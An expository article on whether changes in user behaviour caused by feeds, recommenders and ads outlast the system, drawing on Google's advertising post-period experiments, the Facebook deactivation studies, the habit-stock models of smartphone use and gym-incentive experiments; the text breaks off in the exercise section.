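# Do the Behavioral Effects of Optimizing Systems Persist After the System Is Changed?

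## What it means for an effect to outlast the system that caused it

Social media feeds, video recommenders, search engines and AI assistants choose what to show or say to each person. The companies that run them tune these choices to raise something they can measure, such as minutes spent, clicks or a user's approval. Such software is an *optimizing system*, and its rule for choosing is its *policy*. Most research on these systems is about their effects on people while the systems are running. A smaller, more scattered body of work is relevant to what happens to those people after the company changes the policy, switches the system off or withdraws it.

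Suppose a person spends 40 minutes a day on an app with a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The company switches to an *algorithmic feed*, in which software selects and orders posts for each user, and the person's daily use rises to 60 minutes. A year later, the company restores the old feed. If use immediately returns to 40 minutes, the effect ended with the algorithmic feed. If use stays at 60, the whole effect has outlasted that feed, and if it settles at 50, half of the effect has.

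One person's usage record cannot show whether a system's effect has persisted, because people also use an app less when they change jobs or the weather improves. Researchers therefore compare groups, and which question they answer depends on which groups they compare.

### Switching on and switching off

The *switch-on effect* is the difference a system makes to people who were not using it before. The *switch-off effect* is the difference it makes to take the system away from people already using it. The *after-effect* is the difference that remains between two groups once both face the same system again. With invented figures for the feed above, in minutes of use a day:

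| | On the chronological feed now | On the algorithmic feed now |
|---|---|---|
| New to the algorithmic feed | 40 | 60 |
| Used to the algorithmic feed | 50 | 60 |

The top row shows a switch-on effect of plus 20 minutes. The bottom row, read from right to left, shows a switch-off effect of minus 10 minutes. The left-hand column shows the after-effect. Both groups in that column have the chronological feed, but people who previously had the other feed still use the app 10 minutes more than those who did not.

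If people carried nothing over from the past, the two rows would be identical, and switching the system off would remove exactly the effect that switching it on had added. This symmetry fails whenever past exposure still affects behavior, though many people assume it without noticing. It can also fail where a platform lets people pick their feed, because those already on the algorithmic feed may differ from those who avoided it, and the two experiments then measure different kinds of people.

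The asymmetry makes one common result hard to read. Suppose researchers take the algorithmic feed away from its regular users for several weeks, and their use stays at 60 minutes. Perhaps the feed never had any effect, and these people would have spent 60 minutes on the app anyway. Or perhaps the feed raised their use from 40 to 60 long ago and the increase has stayed. The experiment fills in only the bottom row of the table, and the two stories differ only in the top one. (A small experiment leaves room for a further possibility, that use did fall, by less than the researchers could detect.)

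Large experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found little evidence that returning to a chronological feed altered political attitudes. But as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes, those studies could not determine whether early exposure to the algorithmic feed had already shaped people's views. Researchers need to test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, which is why Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran both experiments at the same time on X, formerly Twitter.

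The persistence of a system's effect is different from the persistence of a correction. Suppose researchers pay people to leave an app for a month, and after returning, these people use it less than a comparison group for the rest of the year. The lasting effect is that of the break, and it is evidence that the habit was at least partly reversible, because people with a fixed habit would have gone straight back to their old level of use. If a feed's effect lasts after the feed is changed, that is evidence that the feed's influence was not fully reversible, at least over the period studied.

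Researchers can tell the two apart by checking which system both groups face at the time of measurement. Both groups have the app after a paid break, and both are back on the old feed after a trial of a new one. The difference also limits what researchers can conclude from a failed correction. If people return from a month away and soon use the app as much as ever, the habit may have survived the month, or the app may have built it up again. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by studying people who stay off the app.

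### Where the effect stays

An effect that survives a change of policy must be stored somewhere, and the place of storage decides what could remove it.

Effects most obviously persist in users, whose habits, beliefs and skills the company cannot roll back. In one Microsoft experiment, a habit outlasted the page that formed it. The experiment replaced a button on the msn.com home page that opened the mail site Outlook.com with one that opened a separate Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) attributes the increase to people who kept clicking because they expected the button to work as it used to. The increase shrank quickly as they learned that it did not, and Microsoft ended the experiment early to spare them the annoyance. That habit faded within days, but a false belief picked up from a feed might last much longer, since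 changing the feed does not by itself contradict the belief. A person who has stopped practicing a task because an assistant did it may also have to practice again to regain the skill.

Some of the effect can remain in the list of accounts a user follows. Gauthier and colleagues found that X users who switched off the algorithmic feed kept following accounts they had started following while it was on. A chronological feed draws on that list, so two people who both use one can see quite different posts, depending on what an algorithm once recommended to them.

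An effect can also persist in the company's own records. A recommender builds a profile of each user from past clicks and views, and restoring last year's policy does not restore last year's profile. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, points out that algorithms can evolve with the training data they collect. Its example is a contextual bandit, a program that learns by trial which option works best for which user and keeps changing even when no developer modifies it. The same policy applied to a different profile will produce different recommendations. If "changing the system" means changing the policy, a profile that remains afterward counts as part of the after-effect, even if nothing in the user's mind has changed.

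Last, the writers, video makers and advertisers who supply the content adapt to whatever a feed rewards, and may keep their new style, staff and equipment after the reward has gone. Ordinary experiments can barely detect this, because they divide users into groups that all draw on the same supply of posts and ads. A change in the supply reaches every group and cancels out of the comparison. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, acknowledge that in their own field, experiments on users are not suited to capturing how advertisers or publishers respond.

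### The post-period: Google's advertising experiments

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang worked in Google's search advertising group and had a commercial reason to care about after-effects. Showing more ads on a search page earns more money in the short term, but users who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads altogether, which the team calls ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect, ads sightedness. Both are changes in the user, so they also affect later searches.

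Companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to the existing version, A, and others to the new version, B. The team found it basically impossible to measure slow changes in users' attitudes reliably by running such a test for a long time and watching whether the gap in clicking widens or narrows. The immediate effect of showing different ads is much larger than the slow change, and it varies with the seasons and with other updates to the search engine, so even small variations in it can hide the slow change.

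They solved this by adding a period before and after the test in which both groups see the same ads. In the first period, the team checks that the groups behave alike. Then one group sees B while the other stays on A, usually for about three months. Finally, both groups see A again. Any gap in clicking that remains during this last stretch, the *post-period*, must come from how the previous months changed the users. Engineers normally compare identically treated groups, in what is called an A/A test, to catch faults in their equipment, but here a gap shows that the effect on users has persisted.

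Let τ be the immediate effect of seeing B instead of A, and let δ be the effect of what users have learned from long exposure to B. During the treatment, the gap between the groups is τ + δ, and we can't tell how much comes from each. In the post-period, both groups see A, so τ drops out and the gap is δ. This assumes that people bring what they learned under B back to A, at least at first, and that the same people stay in the same groups. But Google could track only cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning browser.

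This design gives an answer only after months of treatment, so the team added a second comparison. Each day Google drew a fresh set of users from a large pool that normally saw A, and showed them B for that day only. On any day, then, one group seeing B had seen it for weeks, and another came to it with habits shaped by A. The difference between the two groups is again δ, and the team could track it as it increased. Sadeghi and colleagues simplify the idea to two time windows. One group gets the new version in both windows and another gets it only in the second. In the second window, each group's average contains the same baseline, seasonal influence and τ, so subtracting one from the other leaves what the first group has learned.

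Hohnhold and colleagues plot ten changes to Google's system that altered the number of ads or their ranking. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and exponential curves with one common learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. The new level depended on the quality of the ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it links to, and uses these short-term measures to predict the long-term change. The link with quality also helps answer the objection that the gaps might merely reflect some oddity of browsers that keep their cookies for months, which are unusual, because it is hard to see why ad quality should predict such an oddity.

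Google acted on these results in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, and in what order, to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team says improved the user experience and helped the business.

These experiments show that months under one policy measurably change how users behave under another. Users became sighted as well as blind to ads, which also suggests that their attitude to ads remained adjustable. But the ten curves only show how an effect builds up while the treatment runs, not how it fades after the treatment stops, and people may not unlearn at the same speed as they learned.

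Microsoft has a little evidence on how effects fade, partly because its search engine, Bing, sorted users into fixed "buckets" and reused them in successive experiments. Kohavi (2012) describes a test in which measures unrelated to the change moved unexpectedly. When Microsoft repeated the test with more users, many of the effects disappeared, because the original users had still been reacting to an earlier experiment. In another case, Microsoft ran a treatment for 47 days and kept tracking the same users after switching it off. The treatment's effect on sessions per user, a measure of how often people come back, seemed to disappear at about the third week. But after a bug gave some users a very bad experience, their use had still not fully returned to its earlier level three months later.

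In a similar case, *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* analyzes three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with 10 million people in all. It reports that traffic, searches and clicks were up to 6% lower among people who had seen intrusive ads, and that the reduction continued over sixty days. A handful of cases can't establish how often such effects persist, but they make it unsafe to assume that behavior returns to normal as soon as the system is fixed.

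### How fast an after-effect fades

To compare such cases, researchers can use a half-life, the time an after-effect takes to shrink by half. Go back to the invented feed. Just after the company restores the chronological feed, people with a history of the algorithmic one use the app 10 minutes a day more than people without. Four weeks later the gap is 4 minutes. If the decay is exponential, the gap loses the same fraction of itself every week:

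gap after t weeks = 10 × e^(−kt)

Setting the gap to 4 minutes at t = 4 weeks gives k = ln(10/4) ÷ 4, or about 0.23 per week. The half-life is ln 2 ÷ k, or about three weeks. On this curve, the gap falls to 1.6 minutes after eight weeks and 0.6 after twelve.

The word "if" carries a lot of weight there. Other curves pass through the same two measurements:

| Shape of the decay | Start | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 |
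|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, toward zero | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Exponential, toward a lasting gap of 3 minutes | 10 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Straight line to zero | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the feed has permanently changed people's behavior, by 3 minutes a day, but in the other two rows it has not. A single follow-up at week 4 cannot distinguish the three cases, and many studies have only one follow-up. If a follow-up finds no gap, it also cannot show when the effect vanished, which may have been on the first morning or the day before the follow-up. One measurement of minutes also cannot show whether a surviving effect lies in habit, the list of followed accounts or the company's stored profile.

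More follow-up measurements help, but a few noisy points can look like a trend when there is none. Kohavi shows a graph in which an effect seems to climb steadily over four days, and extending the line would predict success by the end of the week. The two groups were on identical systems, so the true effect was zero. Late follow-ups have other problems. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists unstable cookies and survivorship bias among them. People who delete their cookies look like new users when they return, and those who disliked a change most may leave, so the users who remain at month six can make the change look better than it was.

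The length of exposure also matters, because an effect that has had little time to build leaves little behind. On social media, according to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its eventual size. (They call this a half-life too, but it measures growth.) The effects of advertising can take longer to build. The internet radio service Pandora varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, and *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising (2024)* estimates that listeners' sensitivity to ads was three times what a month-long test would have shown. Most industry experiments last two weeks or less. If researchers switch a feed on for a few weeks, switch it off and find that everything returns to normal, they have tested only the reversal of a few weeks' exposure, but many of the people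 a real correction is meant to help have had the feed for years.

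## Paying people to leave Facebook: the 2018 and 2020 deactivation experiments

Two large American experiments paid people to stop using Facebook, one before the 2018 midterm elections and one before the 2020 presidential election. Both measured the effect of stopping on existing users, and both followed some outcomes for a while after people were free to return. Researchers can rarely run the opposite experiment, which would take adults who have never used Facebook and randomly assign half of them to use it for years.

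### Four weeks off Facebook in 2018

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) report the first experiment in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited people through Facebook ads that offered $30 for a study of internet browsing. The ads did not mention giving up Facebook, to avoid attracting people who already wanted to quit. The researchers accepted only people who said they used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, and offered 2,743 of them money to leave.

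Each person first named the smallest payment they would accept for deactivating their account for four weeks. A computer had already drawn an offer. If the offer was above the amount named, the person had to deactivate and received the whole offer. Otherwise nothing happened. People had reason to answer honestly, because the amount they named affected only whether the deal went ahead, not how much they received. The offer was either $102 or nothing for nearly everyone, so chance determined who left among the 61 percent who had asked for less than $102. The team paid 580 of them to leave and kept 1,081 as a control group.

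The comparison excludes the other 39 percent, who valued Facebook most. Almost a fifth of all participants wanted more than $500 to stay off Facebook for four weeks. If attachment makes a habit harder to break, the experiment provides little evidence about the users with the strongest habits.

Both groups deactivated for 24 hours at the start, so the control group went through the same chore. The team then checked people's public profile pages. The leavers' accounts were off in 90 percent of the checks, against 2 percent for the control group. Because a few people did not comply, the plain difference between the groups, the *intention-to-treat effect*, understates what leaving does to someone who really leaves. The researchers corrected for this with a regression that amounts roughly to a division:

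effect of leaving ≈ intention-to-treat effect ÷ (0.90 − 0.02)

A gap of 10 minutes between the groups would become about 11 minutes for a person who stayed off throughout.

Leaving Facebook freed 60 minutes a day. People reported spending more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They did not replace the news they had been getting on Facebook, and their total time on news fell by 15 percent. Most other results are given in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A shift of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of the group past about 4 percent of the others. An index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD, and an index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD.

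An index combining several measures of political polarization fell by 0.16 SD. *Affective polarization*, how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other, fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. Polarization in opinions on issues such as immigration and policing fell significantly. The largest change was in how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view rather than the other's. This component partly measures what people read, so one would expect it to drop when they lose a source of political news. Without this component, the effect on the index is smaller and not significant at the 5 percent level.

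All these figures describe people who were still off Facebook. They come from a survey that began on November 8, as the four weeks ended, and the daily text messages about mood stopped then too. On December 3 the team sent a short follow-up, but it asked only how much people used the Facebook app, plus some open questions about how their use had changed. The appendix to *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* gives the wording of every outcome, and those on polarization, news knowledge and well-being all refer to the weeks before the November survey. One political measure came later. On November 25 the team emailed everyone links to political causes, and the two groups were equally likely to click. But only about 2 percent of the control group clicked, so the email was unlikely to reveal a difference. The 2018 experiment does not show whether anyone's beliefs, knowledge or well-being stayed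 changed after they returned to Facebook.

### How much people used Facebook afterward

Several weeks after they could return, people who had been paid to leave Facebook reported spending about 11 minutes a day less on the Facebook app than the control group, a difference of 22 percent.

The 11 minutes are a little under a fifth of the 60 that leaving had freed, but this is only a rough guide to how much of the change lasted, because the 60 minutes cover Facebook on every device and the 11 cover only the phone app. Some leavers told interviewers that they had deleted the app and now used Facebook only on a computer, which lowers app use by more than total use. About a quarter of the people in the two groups also gave no figure for app use in December.

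The bigger worry is that most people were estimating their use. The team asked iPhone owners to copy the figure recorded by their phone, and everyone else to estimate. Among the iPhone owners who reported a recorded figure, the reduction was only 8 percent and not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, so this does not show that the effect was absent. But some leavers, having said in November that they planned to cut down, may have given answers in December to match. The reported reduction was almost the same as the planned one.

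The team checked profile pages, so this measure does not depend on anyone's memory. One week after the paid break ended, 11 percent of the leavers still had their accounts deactivated, compared with 3 percent of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5 percent and 2.5 percent. The gap shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.5 in eight weeks. If it was decaying exponentially toward zero, its half-life was just under five weeks. The measure counts people as fully returned even if they log in only once a week.

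Most of the old behavior came back by either measure. The people who had left were using the app for roughly 40 minutes a day in December, and 95 percent of them had active accounts by January.

### Six weeks off Facebook or Instagram in 2020

Two of the same economists helped lead a much larger experiment in 2020, part of a collaboration between academics and Meta. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of each group $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Meta paid the costs but had no power to block publication.

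Before the experiment, about 90 percent of participants used the platform on any given day. After the control group returned, close to 90 percent of its members used the platform each day, compared with 15 to 20 percent of the long-break group, who were still being paid to stay away. These figures come from Meta's own records, which also covered the period after the payments stopped. At the end of December, almost two months after the payments stopped, the long-break group was still less likely to use the platform. Over the whole period after the break, its members spent 23 percent less time on Facebook, or 15 percent less on Instagram, than their control groups.

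These records are the best evidence that a break affects later use. The 23 percent figure is close to the 22 percent from 2018, but it does not depend on memory, and it includes people who ignored the later surveys. It may slightly understate the effect of a six-week break, since the control group had also taken a week off. It is an average over the whole period, so it does not show how fast the effect was fading.

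The two experiments agree less well on politics:

| Effect of the break | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.06 SD (not significant) | −0.03 SD (not significant) | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Polarization on issues | −0.10 SD | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Well-being or emotional state | +0.09 SD | +0.06 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant after adjustment) |
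| Time on the platform after return | −22%, mostly from memory | −23%, from Meta's records | −15%, from Meta's records |

For issue polarization, the 2020 estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that losing one source of political information matters less during a presidential campaign, when people have many others, or that the 2018 and 2020 surveys asked about different issues. Leaving Facebook in 2020 did reduce people's knowledge of recent news by about 0.1 SD, and leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions.

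Unlike the 2018 team, the researchers asked about political attitudes again after people had returned, between December 9 and 23. They found no significant effect on affective polarization, on how legitimate people thought the election was, or on how favorably they viewed Donald Trump. These results don't show whether political effects disappear once people go back, because none of these attitudes had changed significantly in November. Testing that would require following up on something that had changed, most obviously news knowledge or political participation, and these December results include neither.

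The researchers conclude that if access to Facebook adds to polarization, the effect is either small or takes more than five weeks to build up. As with any switch-off experiment, it is also possible that Facebook shifted people's views years ago and the shift has lasted.

In the 2020 surveys, people also reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) combines these answers into one measure. Leaving Facebook improved it by 0.06 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. That is about 22 percent of the average effect of psychological treatments in a review of 419 trials. Leaving Instagram had a smaller effect, which did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the number of outcomes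 tested. The Instagram effect was 0.11 SD among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

These estimates come from the November survey. Allcott and colleagues asked the same questions in December, and in the appendix they use the answers to trace how the control groups' mood changed over time. It fell by about 0.07 SD before the election and rose by about 0.09 SD afterward, though their access to social media did not change. Someone who tracked only the people who left Facebook might have seen their mood improve after they returned and credited Facebook. Testing whether the benefit of the break lasted would require comparing the two groups in December, but the published estimates of the benefit stop in November.

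### Weaker habit or better information

Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for why people used Facebook less after the 2018 break. One is habit. If past use increases the desire to use Facebook now, a month without it weakens that desire. The other is that people learn they enjoy life without Facebook more than they expected, and plan accordingly.

If the after-effect comes from a weakened habit, it should fade as people use Facebook again and the habit returns. An effect that comes from learning might not fade at all, although people do forget. The shrinking gap in deactivated accounts fits the habit explanation somewhat better but does not rule out learning.

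The team also had a more direct test, based on money. Participants twice named their price for staying off Facebook in weeks five to eight, once just after they learned whether they would be leaving for weeks one to four, and again at the end of those weeks. A leaver who knew that a month away would weaken the habit should already ask for less the first time and have no reason to change the price later. But the leavers' price fell over the four weeks, while the control group's rose, perhaps because Thanksgiving was approaching. The difference between the two changes was $14 to $18, depending on how the researchers capped extreme answers, or up to 14 percent of the original price.

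The break changed people's valuation of Facebook in a way they had not foreseen, which counts against the idea that the lower use came entirely from a habit whose workings people understood. The change could still reflect either learning or a habit that took people by surprise. Economists call the second case projection bias, the assumption that what you want next month will be much like what you want today. The leavers' first price for weeks five to eight was well above what they had asked for weeks one to four, apparently in part because they had just seen the $102 offer and took it as a guide. If that influence wore off during the month, some of the later fall in price was not caused by being away from Facebook. The leavers gave their second price before anyone had returned, so it measures how they valued Facebook at the end of the break, not whether the lower valuation lasted.

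Other results point toward learning. About 80 percent of the 2018 leavers thought the break had been good for them. People who started with a better opinion of Facebook were less likely to think so, and they reduced their later use less. In 2020, people who left Facebook came to trust political information on Facebook slightly less but didn't change their view of Instagram, and those who left Instagram showed the reverse pattern. This looks more like people reassessing a particular product than losing interest in scrolling generally. But the 2018 leavers also became more inclined to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less, so not everything they learned was unfavorable.

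Two further experiments could help show whether learning or habit explains why people use Facebook less after a break. In the first, a random group of users would stay on Facebook and read what people who had left for a month said about the experience. Some of these readers should cut down if learning matters, but none should if the cause is purely habit. In the second, people who had already taken one long break would take another. They would have little left to learn, so if their use fell just as much after the second break, habit would be the more likely cause.

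Deleting the app may be a third mechanism, one that could reduce later use even if people's habits were no weaker and they had forgotten what they learned. A person who deletes Facebook from their phone in November faces a small obstacle to using it every day after that. Part of the after-effect would then come from a change to the phone. A change in Facebook's records of people's friends is probably not a cause, because deactivation leaves the profile and friends list as they were.

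### Leaving a platform and changing its policy

These experiments, often cited in arguments about algorithms, paid people to deactivate Facebook and did not change any algorithm. A person who deactivates Facebook loses family photographs, local groups and invitations along with the ranked feed, so the effects of leaving combine the effects of losing the ranking with those of losing the rest of the product. These could cancel out. If the ranking made people angrier while contact with friends made them happier, leaving might not change their mood at all, though correcting the ranking would improve it.

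In 2020, people mostly filled the time they saved with other apps. On the tracked phones, people who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all of the lost time with other apps, according to Allcott and colleagues. Much of the replacement time went to YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Twitter, which have optimizing systems of their own. The experiment therefore replaced one such system with several others, and its small effects partly reflect how similar those systems are.

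The 23 percent reduction in use held up for weeks even though people had returned to a feed that could rebuild their habit. If a company permanently changed its ranking policy instead, that pressure would be gone, and any reduction might last longer. But it might also fade sooner, because people may learn less from a change in ranking than from quitting. Those who give up Facebook for a month know they have done it and can compare life with and without it, while those whose feed is re-ranked overnight may never notice and so learn nothing that would affect their later use.

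Finally, participants left Facebook while their friends stayed, whereas a company that corrects a feed usually corrects it for everyone. Both teams warn that removing many people at once could have different effects from removing a few. In other experiments, the collaboration with Meta came closer to a real correction by letting people keep their accounts and changing only how the feed chose posts.

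## Habits after an incentive ends: phone use, exercise and home energy

People who took a paid break from Facebook used it less for weeks afterward, but the measurements were too few to show how quickly the difference was fading. A 2020 experiment on smartphone use shows this more clearly because it recorded use automatically and reported it for two separate periods after the payments stopped. Studies of gym visits and home electricity use also provide evidence of how quickly effects fade. Some of the electricity studies followed households for years, and the effect faded far more slowly than the effect on phone use.

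### Paying people to use their phones less

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded which app was on the screen every five seconds. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

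A random quarter of the participants could earn $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. That works out to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. The researchers told them about the offer three weeks before it began and kept recording their use for six weeks after it ended.

| Three-week period | Use compared with the control group, minutes a day |
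|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payments | −5 |
| While the payments ran | −56 |
| First three weeks after the payments | −19 |
| Next three weeks | −12 |

The 56-minute reduction was 39 percent of the control group's use. About a third of it remained in the first three weeks after the payments ended, and a little over a fifth in the next three. The margin of error puts that last reduction between about 7 and 18 minutes, so use was very unlikely to have fully recovered when the recording ended.

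The team found no detectable increase in the use of other apps while the payments ran, whereas people who left Instagram in 2020 had moved to other apps. Participants also reported spending slightly less time on the same services on their other devices.

Just before the payments began, participants also predicted that they would still be using the apps less after the payments stopped, and they were roughly right. This counts against learning as the explanation for the after-effect, because participants could not have predicted the effect of something they had not yet learned. Allcott and colleagues still allow that learning, followed by forgetting, may be part of the cause.

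Yet participants barely acted on what they knew. Someone who expects cutting down now to make it easier next month should start as soon as they hear about the payments. Participants cut their use by only 5 minutes a day, mostly soon after the announcement, although any preparation should have been strongest just before the payments began. Without those early weeks, the response was 12 percent of what the team's model predicts for people who fully account for their habits.

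### How a habit stock fades

Economists often treat a habit as a *habit stock*, the accumulated past use that raises the desire to use now. Allcott and colleagues write it like this:

s₍t+1₎ = ρ(s₍t₎ + x₍t₎)

The subscript t numbers the three-week periods, x is a person's daily minutes on the apps during a period, and s is the stock at the start of that period. At the end of each period, the new use goes into the stock, and a fraction ρ (rho) of the total carries over to the next period. Each unit of stock adds λ (lambda) minutes of use. The team estimates ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15.

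These two numbers are enough to trace the after-effect. While the payments ran, the paid group used the apps 55.9 minutes a day less than the control group. It therefore entered the next period with a stock that was lower by 0.299 × 55.9, or 16.7. That reduced its use by 1.15 × 16.7, or 19.2 minutes. In the period after that, the stock was lower by 0.299 × (16.7 + 19.2), or 10.7, which reduced use by 12.3 minutes. The same steps can be carried on past the end of the experiment:

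| Period | Shortfall in stock | Shortfall in use, minutes a day | Measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments running | 0 | 55.9 | Yes |
| Weeks 1–3 after | 16.7 | 19.2 | Yes |
| Weeks 4–6 after | 10.7 | 12.3 | Yes |
| Weeks 7–9 after | 6.9 | 7.9 | No |
| Weeks 10–12 after | 4.4 | 5.1 | No |

The drop from 56 to 19 minutes is mostly the loss of the payment's direct effect, and only the remaining 19 minutes are an after-effect. From then on, each period's gap is 64 percent of the previous one, because ρ(1 + λ) = 0.64, so the gap halves in a little under five weeks. The gap in deactivated accounts after the 2018 Facebook break had about the same half-life, but this may be a coincidence, since the two gaps measure different things.

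The model fits the two follow-up figures perfectly only because the team chose ρ and λ to match them. The margins of error are wide, and ρ could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.49. The model also assumes that the gap eventually closes, but two follow-up figures aren't enough to confirm this. The experiment provides good evidence that most of the effect faded within weeks, but little evidence about whether a small part of it would have lasted for a year.

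### Self-control and the 31 percent

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. This result is easy to confuse with the claim that social media is habit-forming.

Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who happily does a crossword every morning has only a habit, while someone who drinks too much at one party a year may have only a self-control problem. Only habit formation produces an after-effect, but the two can reinforce each other, since giving in to temptation today strengthens the habit that increases use next week.

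To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues gave a random 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. After reaching a limit, most people could get extra time, usually after a wait of up to 20 minutes, but some could not get any. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78 percent still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. The tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

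The 31 percent comes from combining this result with the habit model. In the first three weeks, the tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the team assumes that this is the direct effect of removing temptation. Lower use then shrinks the habit stock, which lowers use again, and so on until it settles. At that point, the stock no longer changes from one period to the next, so s = ρ(s + x), or s = ρx ÷ (1 − ρ). The full long-run effect is then:

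24.3 ÷ (1 − λρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Forty-eight minutes is 31 percent of the original 153. About half of it is the direct effect of temptation, and habit adds the rest. The figure is an estimate of how much less people would use these apps if they permanently stopped giving in to temptation. It is not the share of use that would remain after a company changed its app, and it does not mean that 31 percent of users are addicted.

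The evidence for the second half of the 48 minutes is weaker than for the first. If lower use shrinks the habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, passing 40 minutes a day by the fourth three-week period under the team's own values for ρ and λ. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The team acknowledges this discrepancy and suggests that people's motivation to keep to their limits may have worn off, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. On the other hand, the team assumed that the tool removed all temptation, and most of the alternative assumptions the team tried gave estimates above 48 minutes.

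Individual effects also vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that the effect of self-control problems is below 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and above 60 minutes for 32 percent.

### Habits as responses to cues

In the stock model, the strength of a habit depends only on how much someone has done something and how long ago. Psychologists usually define a habit more narrowly, as an automatic response to a cue, such as a place, a time of day or the action just before. After enough repetitions, sitting down on the bus is enough to make a person reach for their phone without deciding to. The people who kept clicking the changed mail button on msn.com were probably responding in this way to its familiar position.

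On this account, a habit weakens when the context changes, because the cue no longer appears, and it can return when the cue does. The two accounts differ most over long absences. In the stock model, more than two thirds of the stock is lost every three weeks without use, so someone who returns to an app after six months has practically no habit left. If the habit is tied to a cue, such as a bus route, the same person might resume it within days of riding that route again with the app on their phone. A researcher who followed up only during the six months away would miss this return and record the habit as gone.

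Most research on the timing of habits is about how they form. *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*, a 2024 study, describes five earlier studies in which people tried for about three months to repeat a new behavior once a day after a chosen cue, and regularly rated how automatic it felt. Typically, the ratings rose fast at first and then more slowly as they approached a ceiling.

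In the most widely quoted of these studies, Lally and colleagues (2010) found that the median participant took 66 days to get close to that ceiling. Individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days, but the longest are extrapolations because the study lasted only 12 weeks. Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) instead looked for predictable behavior in large sets of records, and found that people typically take months to form a gym habit, while hospital workers take weeks to form a handwashing habit.

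Habit strength varies with the behavior and the circumstances. *Time to Form a Habit*, a 2024 review, reports stronger habits for drinking water than for exercise or eating fruit and vegetables, and for behaviors people had chosen themselves. In one of the studies it covers, people who stretched in the morning formed stronger habits than those who stretched in the evening. Habit strength also varies widely between people attempting similar things. *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation* (2026) followed 41 people who tried to exercise more during COVID-19 lockdowns. Their habits strengthened on average over 12 weeks, but some people formed no habit, and neither a straight line nor a curve that levels off fit the group well.

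These findings don't show how long habits of checking feeds take to form or fade. People in the studies practiced once a day, whereas surveys cited by Allcott and colleagues found that Americans check their phones 50 to 80 times a day. The time a habit takes to form also doesn't indicate how long it takes to fade, and as recently as 2024, *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life* noted a lack of research on that question.

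### After payments for going to the gym

Exercise is a useful comparison because gyms record visits and don't keep redesigning their equipment to hold people's attention. *Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports two experiments with university students who already had free gym membership. At the University of Chicago, some students earned $25 for one visit and a further $100 for eight more over the next four weeks. At the University of California, San Diego, every student received $175 for attending three health checks, but one group also had to visit the gym eight times in a month. Because pay was equal in San Diego, extra money cannot explain any difference in later visits.

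| Average gym visits a week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, control group | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Chicago, eight extra visits | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| San Diego, control group | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

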